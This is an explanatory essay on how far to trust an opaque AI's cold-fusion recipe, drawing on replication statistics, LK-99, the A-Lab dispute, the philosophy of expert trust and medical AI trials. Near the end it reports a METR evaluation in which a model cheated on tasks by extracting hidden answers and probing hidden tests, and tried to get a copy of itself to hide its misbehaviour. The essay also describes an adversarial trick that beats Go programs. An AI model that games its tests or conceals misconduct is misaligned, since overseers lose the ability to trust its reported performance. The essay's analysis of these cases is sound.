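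The machine could reduce this problem by giving the technicians measurements to check along the way, such as the hardness of the foil after step 150. It could also provide a second recipe that needs the same skills but makes something whose behaviour physicists can already predict. A team that succeeded with the second recipe would show its competence without relying on the disputed result. The team might still miss something nobody had thought to check, like the transformer's inductance. But if several teams matched the measurements and succeeded with the second recipe, yet failed with the first, that would be strong evidence against the first recipe.

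### Repairing a recipe without a theory

People can use a theory to work out where to look when something goes wrong. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and Szymanski and colleagues attributed 11 of these failures to steps that release too little energy to go quickly. More heat and better mixing were obvious remedies, and the team used them to make the two extra materials by hand.

The A-Lab's own program used the same kind of theory. One recipe for a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen first formed two intermediates that had very little energy left to release when they reacted to form the target. The program looked for other starting powders and found a route through a different intermediate, which had almost ten times as much energy left to release. The yield rose by about 70%.

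The laser builders had much less to go on. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't explain why the copy failed, and gave up.

Technicians with a cold fusion device would be in a similar position. If exactly one of the 400 steps is wrong, and a slightly higher or lower setting would fix it, there are 800 changes to try. If each attempt takes three months, a laboratory that tries them one at a time could need 200 years. If two steps are wrong, changing one at a time may never reveal either of them.

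The search would be much quicker if one team had a working device and another team's device stayed cold, even if neither team understood it. The unsuccessful team could do steps 1 to 200, then send the half-finished device to the successful team for the rest. If the finished device worked, the unsuccessful team's mistake would be in the later steps, and otherwise it would be in the first 200. Each further exchange would halve the number of steps that could contain the mistake, so nine exchanges would be enough to find a single mistake among 400 steps. But this method requires at least one team to have a working device.

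### How much a positive test should change people's minds

A test can give a *false positive*, meaning that a recipe passes even though it doesn't work. How much this matters depends on how likely the recipe was to work before the test. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 recipes work, so a recipe chosen at random has a 1% chance of working. A test passes 95% of the recipes that work and 5% of those that don't.

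The test will pass 95 of the 100 working recipes. It will also pass 495 of the 9,900 duds, so only 95 of the 590 recipes that pass work. A recipe that passes therefore has a 16% chance of working, even though the test sounds fairly accurate.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that the recipe works start at 1 to 99, and a positive result multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, which gives 19 to 99. A successful independent replication, by people with their own equipment and no stake in the first result, multiplies them by 19 again, which gives 361 to 99, or a 78% chance.

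One very reliable test can give stronger evidence than two ordinary ones. If a test has a false positive rate of 0.01%, about one dud in the whole collection will pass. A recipe that passes this one test then has a 99% chance of working.

The second factor of 19 is justified only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose that 99 of the duds have a flaw that fools every laboratory, such as an impurity that the recipe produces. The first test still passes 495 duds, these 99 plus 396 that pass by chance. In the second test, the 99 pass again, along with about 16 of the 396. About 90 working recipes also pass both tests, so a recipe that passes both has a 44% chance of working instead of 78%.

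| Result | Working recipes that pass | Duds that pass | Chance that a passing recipe works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two tests with some shared flaws | 90 | 115 | 44% |
| One test with 0.01% false positives | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Testing in more laboratories wouldn't help much. At most 100 working recipes could pass every test, and the 99 duds with the shared flaw would always pass too, so the chance that a passing recipe works could never rise much above half. To raise it further, someone would have to look for the flaw itself.

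A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to achieve, because it has to cover human mistakes and fraud as well as faulty instruments. If mislabeling or cheating produces a false positive in one test out of a thousand, the false positive rate is at least 0.1%. One positive result would then give about a 91% chance that the recipe works.

The 1% starting figure is only an illustration and is probably generous to the fusion recipe. A physicist who gave the recipe a one-in-a-million chance would still think it had less than a 1% chance after the very reliable test. They could reasonably ask for several kinds of evidence, such as heat, neutrons and tritium, each with different weaknesses.

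A failed attempt may also reveal little about whether a recipe works. If technicians always carry out the steps correctly, a negative result from the ordinary test lowers the chance that the recipe works from 1% to about 0.05%. But if they carry out a working recipe correctly only one time in five, 81 of the 100 working recipes will test negative along with 9,405 duds. The laboratory will then have spent months on work that lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.85%.

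### LK-99

A shared flaw caused worldwide confusion in 2023. That July, a start-up in Seoul published claims that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure (University of Illinois, 2023). Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The recipe was public, so laboratories around the world tried it.

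The Korean team reported a sudden change in their sample at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at Illinois who specialises in copper sulfide, recognised the temperature. Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023) explains that for every part of LK-99, the recipe leaves 17 parts of copper and 5 parts of sulfur. Some of the copper and sulfur forms copper sulfide, whose structure changes near that temperature. In *Solving the LK-99 puzzle*, Jain concluded that people had mistaken a different property of the copper sulfide for superconductivity.

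Other researchers tested the explanation directly. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) describes samples made by closely following the published recipe, which showed the same strange electrical and magnetic behaviour as the originals. A sample without copper sulfide showed none of this behaviour and barely conducted electricity. Copper sulfide by itself did show the sudden changes. Another group, in *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu₂S* (2023), also reproduced the sharp drop in resistance but never saw the resistance reach zero.

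These laboratories had their own equipment and no stake in the original claim, yet they followed the recipe and reproduced its misleading signals. Repeating it more times would have produced more of these signals. The researchers made progress by separating the two substances and measuring each one. Teams testing the fusion recipe could similarly leave out one ingredient at a time and check whether the heat disappears.

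Jain needed to know a lot about copper sulfide to find the mistake, but he didn't need a theory of LK-99. Physicists could likewise find an ordinary explanation for the fusion device's heat without understanding the machine's theory. They should show the results to specialists in the metals, gases and instruments involved, as well as to fusion experts.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The A-Lab had a similar problem identifying what it had made. The original 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. To decide whether a recipe had worked, the laboratory's programs compared each powder's X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target.

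In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these 41 compounds and two more that the team had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. They argued that the programs had misidentified the product in most cases and that the remaining compounds were already known.

Many of the disagreements are about how atoms are arranged. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assign each element its own positions in a crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixture of their salts. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so a good match with the target's pattern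 doesn't show that the sample contains the target.

They also criticise looking only for evidence that confirms a claim. Before announcing a new material, chemists should check whether known materials, including leftover ingredients and contaminants, could explain the pattern. This check would also have helped with LK-99.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) partly accepted the criticism. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The word no longer appears in the paper's title. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 compounds and listed four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis.

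The correction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. A chemist can accept that the A-Lab made 36 of its targets by this standard and still agree with Leeman and colleagues that many of the products were already known. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the team, had already conceded in 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Malone's 2026 article still gives the original figure of 41 novel materials, so people who rely on summaries may not hear about a correction for some time.

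The machine that wrote the fusion recipe might also analyse the test results. It could be very good at this, but if it looked only for signs of fusion, it could make the same mistake as the A-Lab's programs. The testers should also give the raw measurements to people who will analyse them separately and try to find another explanation.

### What a success supports

If several laboratories built the device, ruled out other sources of heat and measured 100 watts of fusion power each time, they would have strong evidence that the recipe works, but only under the conditions they tried. If they all bought their foil from the same supplier, the device might depend on that foil, as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip.

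The laboratories could widen the range by changing the conditions deliberately. But just ten settings with three values each would have 59,049 combinations. Engineers often avoid testing every combination by assuming that most settings act separately. They can usually justify this assumption with a theory or long experience, but at first they would have neither for the fusion device.

The behaviour of a larger device would be especially hard to predict. Doubling the small device's length, width and height would give it eight times the volume but only four times the surface. If the fusion happens throughout the metal, the larger device might produce 800 watts, and each square centimetre of its surface would have to shed twice as much heat. The metal would become hotter, which might stop the fusion or speed it up. If the fusion happens only at the surface, the larger device might produce 400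 watts. Measurements on the small device alone wouldn't show which to expect. The laser builders had trouble with larger lasers too, and one of them told Collins that the big ones worked perhaps one day in five.

As with Ptolemy's astronomy, success wouldn't show that the theory is true. One laser laboratory added a row of wires to its laser to make the electric field less even. This improved the discharge, but the builders then found that the wires worked differently than they had intended.

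Success would still give the theory some support, because it predicted heat where accepted physics predicted almost none. Physicists could test the theory further by asking the machine to predict the results of changes nobody had tried. It might predict 140 watts from a thicker foil and no heat from a foil containing a little silver. If many such predictions came true, physicists would have good reason to use the theory for similar devices, even if they couldn't follow it, but much less reason to rely on it for a power station.

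## What could justify trust in an expert whose reasoning is closed to us?

Building the fusion device would take months and require thick shielding, so before there is anything to measure, somebody has to decide whether the recipe is worth testing. Apart from checks on paper, the main evidence at that point is where the recipe came from. People are often in this position with human experts, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when it makes sense to believe an expert whose reasons one can't follow.

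### Trust among scientists

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that someone can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it if they have good reasons to think that somebody else does. Hardwig accepted the theory of relativity but suspected, having struggled and failed with first-year calculus, that no amount of study would enable him to understand the evidence for it. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would hold cruder and less tested beliefs.

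Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter, with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

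In Hardwig's account, a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. The 99 physicists collectively had that evidence, but with the fusion recipe the chain ends at a machine. Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's claim that the person who trusts has no evidence, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. If an expert's word is itself evidence, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the expert is right, and people could treat the machine's output like an instrument reading.

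In 1991, Hardwig added that relying on a scientist means relying on that person's character. The scientist has to be truthful, competent, careful and aware of where their competence ends. Hardwig had accepted in 1985 that a layperson may refuse to believe an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. Such suspicions matter less among colleagues, who can test each other's arguments. Nobody can test the argument behind the fusion recipe, so even the best nuclear physicist is in the position of a layperson.

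### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that trust need not be blind, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Goldman considered a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise, signs of bias, and track records. The fusion recipe presents a similar choice between the machine's output and the view of nearly every physicist.

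Physicists can't judge the machine's argument directly, but Goldman describes how a debate can give indirect evidence of who knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, a listener who can't assess the rebuttals still has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice in debating. This makes the method especially weak for language models, which can produce fluent answers whether or not they are right. Physicists would learn more by asking questions whose answers they could check, such as how the foil's resistance should change during the first hour.

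We appraise human experts partly by their degrees and professional licences. Goldman argues that if some people have proved to be experts, the people they trained probably have similar abilities. The inference from an old version of a machine to a new one is weaker, because retraining can introduce new faults. Outside organisations test AI models, but a good result on tasks with known answers doesn't guarantee that a model's claim about unknown physics is correct.

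Evidence of bias is easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The fusion machine's owner may profit from a spectacular announcement, and the machine's training may have rewarded answers that people liked. Outsiders can investigate both, but finding no sign of bias would be only a weak reason to believe the recipe.

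A source's *track record*, its past successes and failures on claims that people later checked, is the kind of evidence that carries over best. Goldman asked how novices could check an expert's past answers without knowing the subject. He replied that a claim novices can't judge now can become easy for them to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repair worked.

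Luck is also an unlikely explanation for success when there are countless possible answers. Goldman mentions the series of steps that would land a spaceship on the moon, and a recipe with 400 steps is comparable. If a machine had produced 50 long recipes for surprising devices and most of them had worked, somebody who understood none of them could still reasonably conclude that their success wasn't luck. People can build a machine's record much faster than a person's by requesting hundreds of recipes for cheap, harmless products and testing a random sample.

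### When several machines agree

Agreement from other experts is the one item on the list that could seem easy to supply, since anyone with access to the machine can run it a thousand times. Goldman showed with a short calculation why this might be worthless. Suppose the machine endorses 90% of the recipes that work and 10% of those that don't. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that a recipe works by 90 ÷ 10, or 9. If a second machine also endorses the recipe, the odds grow by a further factor:

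P(second endorses, given that the first did and the recipe works) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first did and the recipe doesn't work)

An exact copy of the first machine, run in exactly the same way, always agrees with it, so both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the copy's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that a follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if the follower is no more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

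A machine that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would contribute another factor of 9. A machine trained on similar data would fall somewhere between. Suppose it endorses 95% of the working recipes that the first machine endorsed, and also 60% of the duds that the first machine endorsed. Its factor is then only about 1.6. If the recipe had a 1% chance of working to begin with, the results are:

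| Who endorses the recipe | Odds multiplied by | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 9 | 8% |
| The machine and an exact copy | 9 | 8% |
| The machine and a similarly trained one | 14 | 13% |
| The machine and one with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 45% |

These percentages are invented, but language models do share many mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

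Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some force for human followers, because someone who picked one guru out of many may have picked well, and then the choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But copies of a machine don't choose which machine to agree with, so physicists would do better to seek a second opinion from a model with different training data, or from people whose job is to find faults in the recipe.

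### Computational reliabilism

*Reliabilism* offers a more general answer to epistemic opacity: a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this view to computer simulations. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow every step.

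Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require people to know why a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because scientists do ask this about their methods, and anyone who calls a checking procedure reliable should be able to give reasons. They describe four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
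- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers look for a result that several different models share, and for the common structure that produces it.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic.

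By these standards, nobody is justified in believing the fusion recipe before a test, which seems right. No measurements support its main claim, models built on accepted physics predict almost no heat, and experts expect the recipe to fail. Only the machine's history could count in its favour.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and sorts the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, sound connections to existing scientific knowledge, and acceptance by a community that has debated and tested the results. Durán's main example shows why technical performance isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos, some of convicted or wanted people and the rest of people with no convictions. Given one photo from each group, the network could tell which was which about 95% of the time. When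 they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán argues that this gave Wu and Zhang no reason to believe that anyone was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network ignored. Critics suggested a simpler explanation for the high score: people in one set of photos were smiling more often.

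The account has several weaknesses. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of checks ends, since each method of establishing reliability must itself be reliable. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the signs against each other when they conflict. They could conflict badly for the fusion recipe, because a machine with an excellent technical record might make a claim that contradicts existing physics. If agreement with existing physics counted for too much, nobody could be justified in believing a machine that discovered something truly new.

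Reliabilism also faces an old objection, the *generality problem*. How reliable a process is depends on the class of cases considered, and the fusion recipe belongs to many classes. The machine might be right in 99% of its claims in science, 80% of its claims about new devices, and none of its claims that contradict well-tested theory. The definition doesn't determine which figure to use. A cautious person would use the narrowest class with enough cases to give a meaningful figure, but there may be hardly any cases for the most surprising claims.

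### Treating the recipe as a hypothesis

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, doubts that anyone has yet shown how to justify a neural network's outputs without examining its inner logic or relying on past accuracy alone. But Duede argues that scientists often don't need such a justification, because they can use an opaque output to decide what to investigate, then justify the finding by other means. Philosophers call these two stages the context of discovery and the context of justification.

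One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its algebraic properties, so they trained a neural network to predict one algebraic number, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there probably was a connection. They worked out which three measurements mattered most, conjectured a formula, and corrected it when they found exceptions. They then proved a theorem, and the proof doesn't depend on the network.

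In Duede's other example, a network predicted the locations of aftershocks much better than the accepted theory of earthquakes. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85 and the theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network. This was embarrassing for deep learning enthusiasts, but it doesn't undermine Duede's argument, because the evidence for the three quantities doesn't depend on the network being the best predictor.

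The fusion recipe is like a conjecture about knots in that nobody would need to trust the machine to believe the result if the device produced heat and neutrons under good controls. But testing the recipe means following it, at considerable cost and risk, whereas a wrong conjecture about knots wastes a few weeks and hurts no one. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when a high-stakes decision is based on an output, and the decision to build the device is such a decision.

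Technicians can reduce the risk by starting with a smaller device, but they can't test everything. If a machine produced 1,000 such recipes and each took three months, one laboratory would need 250 years. Somebody would have to choose which to try, based partly on how far they trusted the source. Duede's argument therefore works best for hypotheses that are safe to test and need little time or money.

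### How doctors judged opaque advice

Doctors have faced the question of whether to trust a computer's advice since the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules. It was less opaque than a neural network, because a doctor could ask which rules it had used. But in a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, the judges saw only the prescriptions.

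The researchers took ten cases of meningitis and compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time and the faculty specialists' between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. MYCIN beat the best faculty specialist by only two of the 80 ratings each received, so the result only shows that it was about as good as the specialists.

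Blinding prevented the judges from favouring colleagues or marking down a computer. It worked because they treated meningitis themselves and could recognise a good prescription. Physicists could not rate the fusion recipe by reading its steps, so they would have to judge it by its results.

MYCIN never came into routine use. In 1981 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe published a survey of what physicians wanted from such programs. The physicians ranked the ability to explain advice first and never making an incorrect diagnosis near the bottom. This preference makes sense, because a doctor who can see the reasons may notice when a program has overlooked something about a patient. But the survey did not test whether explanations improved physicians' decisions.

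The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that a system's accuracy should matter more than whether its reasoning can be explained. Doctors already rely on unexplained treatments such as lithium, and medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. London therefore thinks it can be safer to verify a system's accuracy in careful studies, and to use it only for the tasks on which it proved accurate, than to insist on an explanation.

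A case involving heart drugs supports him. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. The explanation was plausible, but in a large trial 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the kind of evidence that London asks for. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores, whereas two normally read every scan. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms.

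Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore reported *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not appreciably worse.

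This is good evidence for one program, used with radiologists, on women like those in the trial. The researchers could get it because they had a hundred thousand similar cases and could find out within about two years which women had developed cancer. The fusion recipe is a single case of a new kind, so London's argument supports testing it but not yet trusting it.

### Where a track record misleads

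A perfect record can be weaker evidence than it looks. If 3% of a machine's recipes fail, a random sample of 100 will still contain no failures about one time in twenty. The fusion recipe also wouldn't be a random draw from the machine's past work.

Most of a machine's successes may come from easy cases. Suppose people have checked 1,000 of its claims and found 990 right. Of the 1,000, 980 agreed with accepted physics, and 978 of those were right. The other 20 contradicted accepted physics, and only 12 of those were right. For a new claim that contradicts accepted physics, the relevant success rate is therefore 60%, not 99%.

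Selective reporting can do even more damage. A company that tries 1,000 recipes with a 5% success rate will have about 50 successes to publish, and outsiders who see only these will think the machine is extraordinary. The company could prevent this by depositing every recipe with an independent body before anyone tries it, so that outsiders could count the failures too.

Changed conditions can also make a good record irrelevant. Durán recounts that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments successfully in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to local doctors' judgements. The consequences were worse with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. An older model, the Therac-20, had some of the same software faults, but its hardware safety locks prevented overdoses.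 The manufacturer replaced some of these locks with software in the new model, and the faults became deadly.

Some weaknesses remain hidden through millions of successes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late, presumably because such rings had rarely come up in its training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

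The trick also works against Go programs from other teams, so comparing several programs' evaluations would not reliably have exposed the mistake. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including extra training on such positions and a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. Nobody seems to have published a lasting fix since.

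A search can find such weaknesses even when, as with the fusion recipe, no opponent is trying to fool the machine. If the machine considered ten million recipes and chose the one with the highest predicted heat, it would tend to select one whose heat it had overestimated. Its prediction for that recipe could be badly wrong even if its predictions were accurate on average.

### Competence and honesty

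A track record is mainly evidence of competence. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because a swindler may repay several small loans to obtain a large one. The distinction applies to a machine even if it has no intentions. A machine is competent if it can produce correct answers, and honest if its output matches what its computation best supports. A competent machine can still give a false answer if its training rewarded answers that pass a test more than answers that are true.

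The research group METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's new flagship model. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs.

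METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or to use a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of its ability depended on how METR scored such attempts:

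- as failures: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- left out: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- as successes: more than 270 hours

The lowest figure is similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, an earlier model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

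No scoring rule fully solves the problem of cheating. Counting cheating as success measures skill at beating the test, while counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task properly. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the record was least reliable for difficult work, where anyone considering the fusion recipe would most need it. METR also could not adjust for cheating it had not detected.

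If a machine's training rewarded recipes whenever the instruments registered fusion, it might likewise produce recipes that make them register fusion when none has occurred. For example, the device could become hot and set off a heat-sensitive neutron detector like the one at Georgia Tech. Physicists who build up the machine's track record should therefore keep some of their measurements out of its training and instructions, and examine how each success came about before adding it to the record.

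A record with no detected cheating would be reassuring only if the testers had good reason to think they would have caught any. METR took some comfort from how visible Sol's faults were, since the same monitoring would probably have caught worse ones. It would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's own monitoring had already found Sol attempting to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR argues that testers can't settle the question before a model's release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Methods for detecting what a model internally represents as true might help if they prove reliable.

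Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If the owner of the fusion machine had the same power over its testers, the lack of a critical report would give us little reason to trust the recipe.

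## What harm could remain after the recipe has worked?

After several laboratories have confirmed that the fusion recipe works, the device might still injure people in a way nobody tested for, or too rarely or slowly for the tests to have caught it. Once the plans are public, somebody might also use them for a purpose the testers never considered.

### A generator that works as advertised

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagined somebody asking GPT-N, a future language model, for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works, the builder puts the plans online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. The builder would have learned this by asking the model, but never asked. With the plans everywhere, somebody eventually works it out.

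The argument depends on two premises, one about information and one about people. Nobody in the story lies, and the generator has no defect.

The premise is that nobody can take back information once it has spread. Wentworth was answering the proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to actions people can undo. Wentworth's argument is that an AI that shares no information can do very little, so a useful one will do things that nobody can undo. This argument seems too strong for the fusion recipe, because a small group could keep 400 steps to itself for a while, but it is hard to dispute for plans that anyone can download.

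Wentworth assumes that people don't fully know what they want and can't work out every consequence of a large change, so they often don't know which questions to ask. Someone using a table saw can see what to avoid, but people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, whose dangers they are least likely to notice. He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He would rather have designers build the safety in, as they do with saws that stop when the blade touches skin. Designers then have to get it right once, instead of relying on users to get it right every time.

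### Replies to the scenario

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, first replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that an argument about risk should show that the risk is reasonably large or worth working on. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

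Shah found this clearer but still thought the conclusion too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them, and AI systems could help them do both. If the risk falls fast enough, the total stays small however long people use a technology. For example, a 1% chance of disaster in the first year that halves every year gives a total chance of only about 2% over all time, whereas a constant 1% a year gives a 63% chance over a century.

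The lever story supports Shah too, since people noticed the accidents and fixed the cause. The same could happen with the fusion device if its early accidents were small, visible and easy to trace. Learning from accidents would help much less if the first one were a catastrophe, or if thousands of strangers had already built the device from a faulty version of the plans, because people might not be able to change the devices already in use.

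A later commenter, Noosphere89, objected that the story is about misuse of a dangerous technology that became available to everyone, not about a misaligned machine. Noosphere89's remedy was to keep powerful models closed and control what people can do with them. The description seems right, because GPT-N does what its user asks. But Wentworth had already argued, in response to a similar proposal, that restricted access is necessary but not sufficient, because a small group with good intentions could ask for a generator, never think of the bomb, and release the plans.

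Another commenter pointed out that making a weapon takes materials as well as a design. Governments can still control materials after plans have spread, so a danger can sometimes be contained even after publication. That protection would disappear if the plans required only materials that anyone could buy.

Abram Demski suggested that a machine should help only when it has good reason to believe that the user understands the implications. In the scenario, it would discuss the generator with the user until the consequences for society were clear. Users who couldn't follow the physics might still understand a warning that "anyone with these plans could hurt a lot of people", but it would be hard to know whether the warning was true.

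### When the answer is as opaque as the recipe

Testers should ask the machine what could go wrong. But if it replies that the device is harmless, for reasons no physicist can assess, asking has helped little, because the testers have to trust the machine again. They may also have less evidence for this claim than for a promise of 100 watts, which they can check with a calorimeter.

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. To the lord, the work looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord lacks the background to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could test the warning by making the powder himself, but that would mean following a procedure he doesn't understand,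 from a source he can't trust, to find out whether it is dangerous.

A warning is still more useful than a reassurance, because technicians can test it. If the machine's output includes a warning that the foil overheats when its cooling stops for 40 seconds, they can stop the cooling from behind a shield to check. No such experiment could confirm that nothing will ever go wrong. A false warning also usually wastes only time, although a list of 10,000 possible dangers would help little more than no list.

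### What a clean record rules out

Some dangers are hard to find even when people know exactly what to look for, because they are rare. Suppose that each run of the device has the same chance p of a serious failure, and that runs don't affect each other. The chance of n good runs in a row is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 good runs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a device that failed this often would be unlikely to have such a clean record. In general, the chance of n good runs in a row falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result known as the *rule of three*. For fewer than about 30 runs, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is noticeably lower than 3/n.

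| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one run a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 8,200 years |

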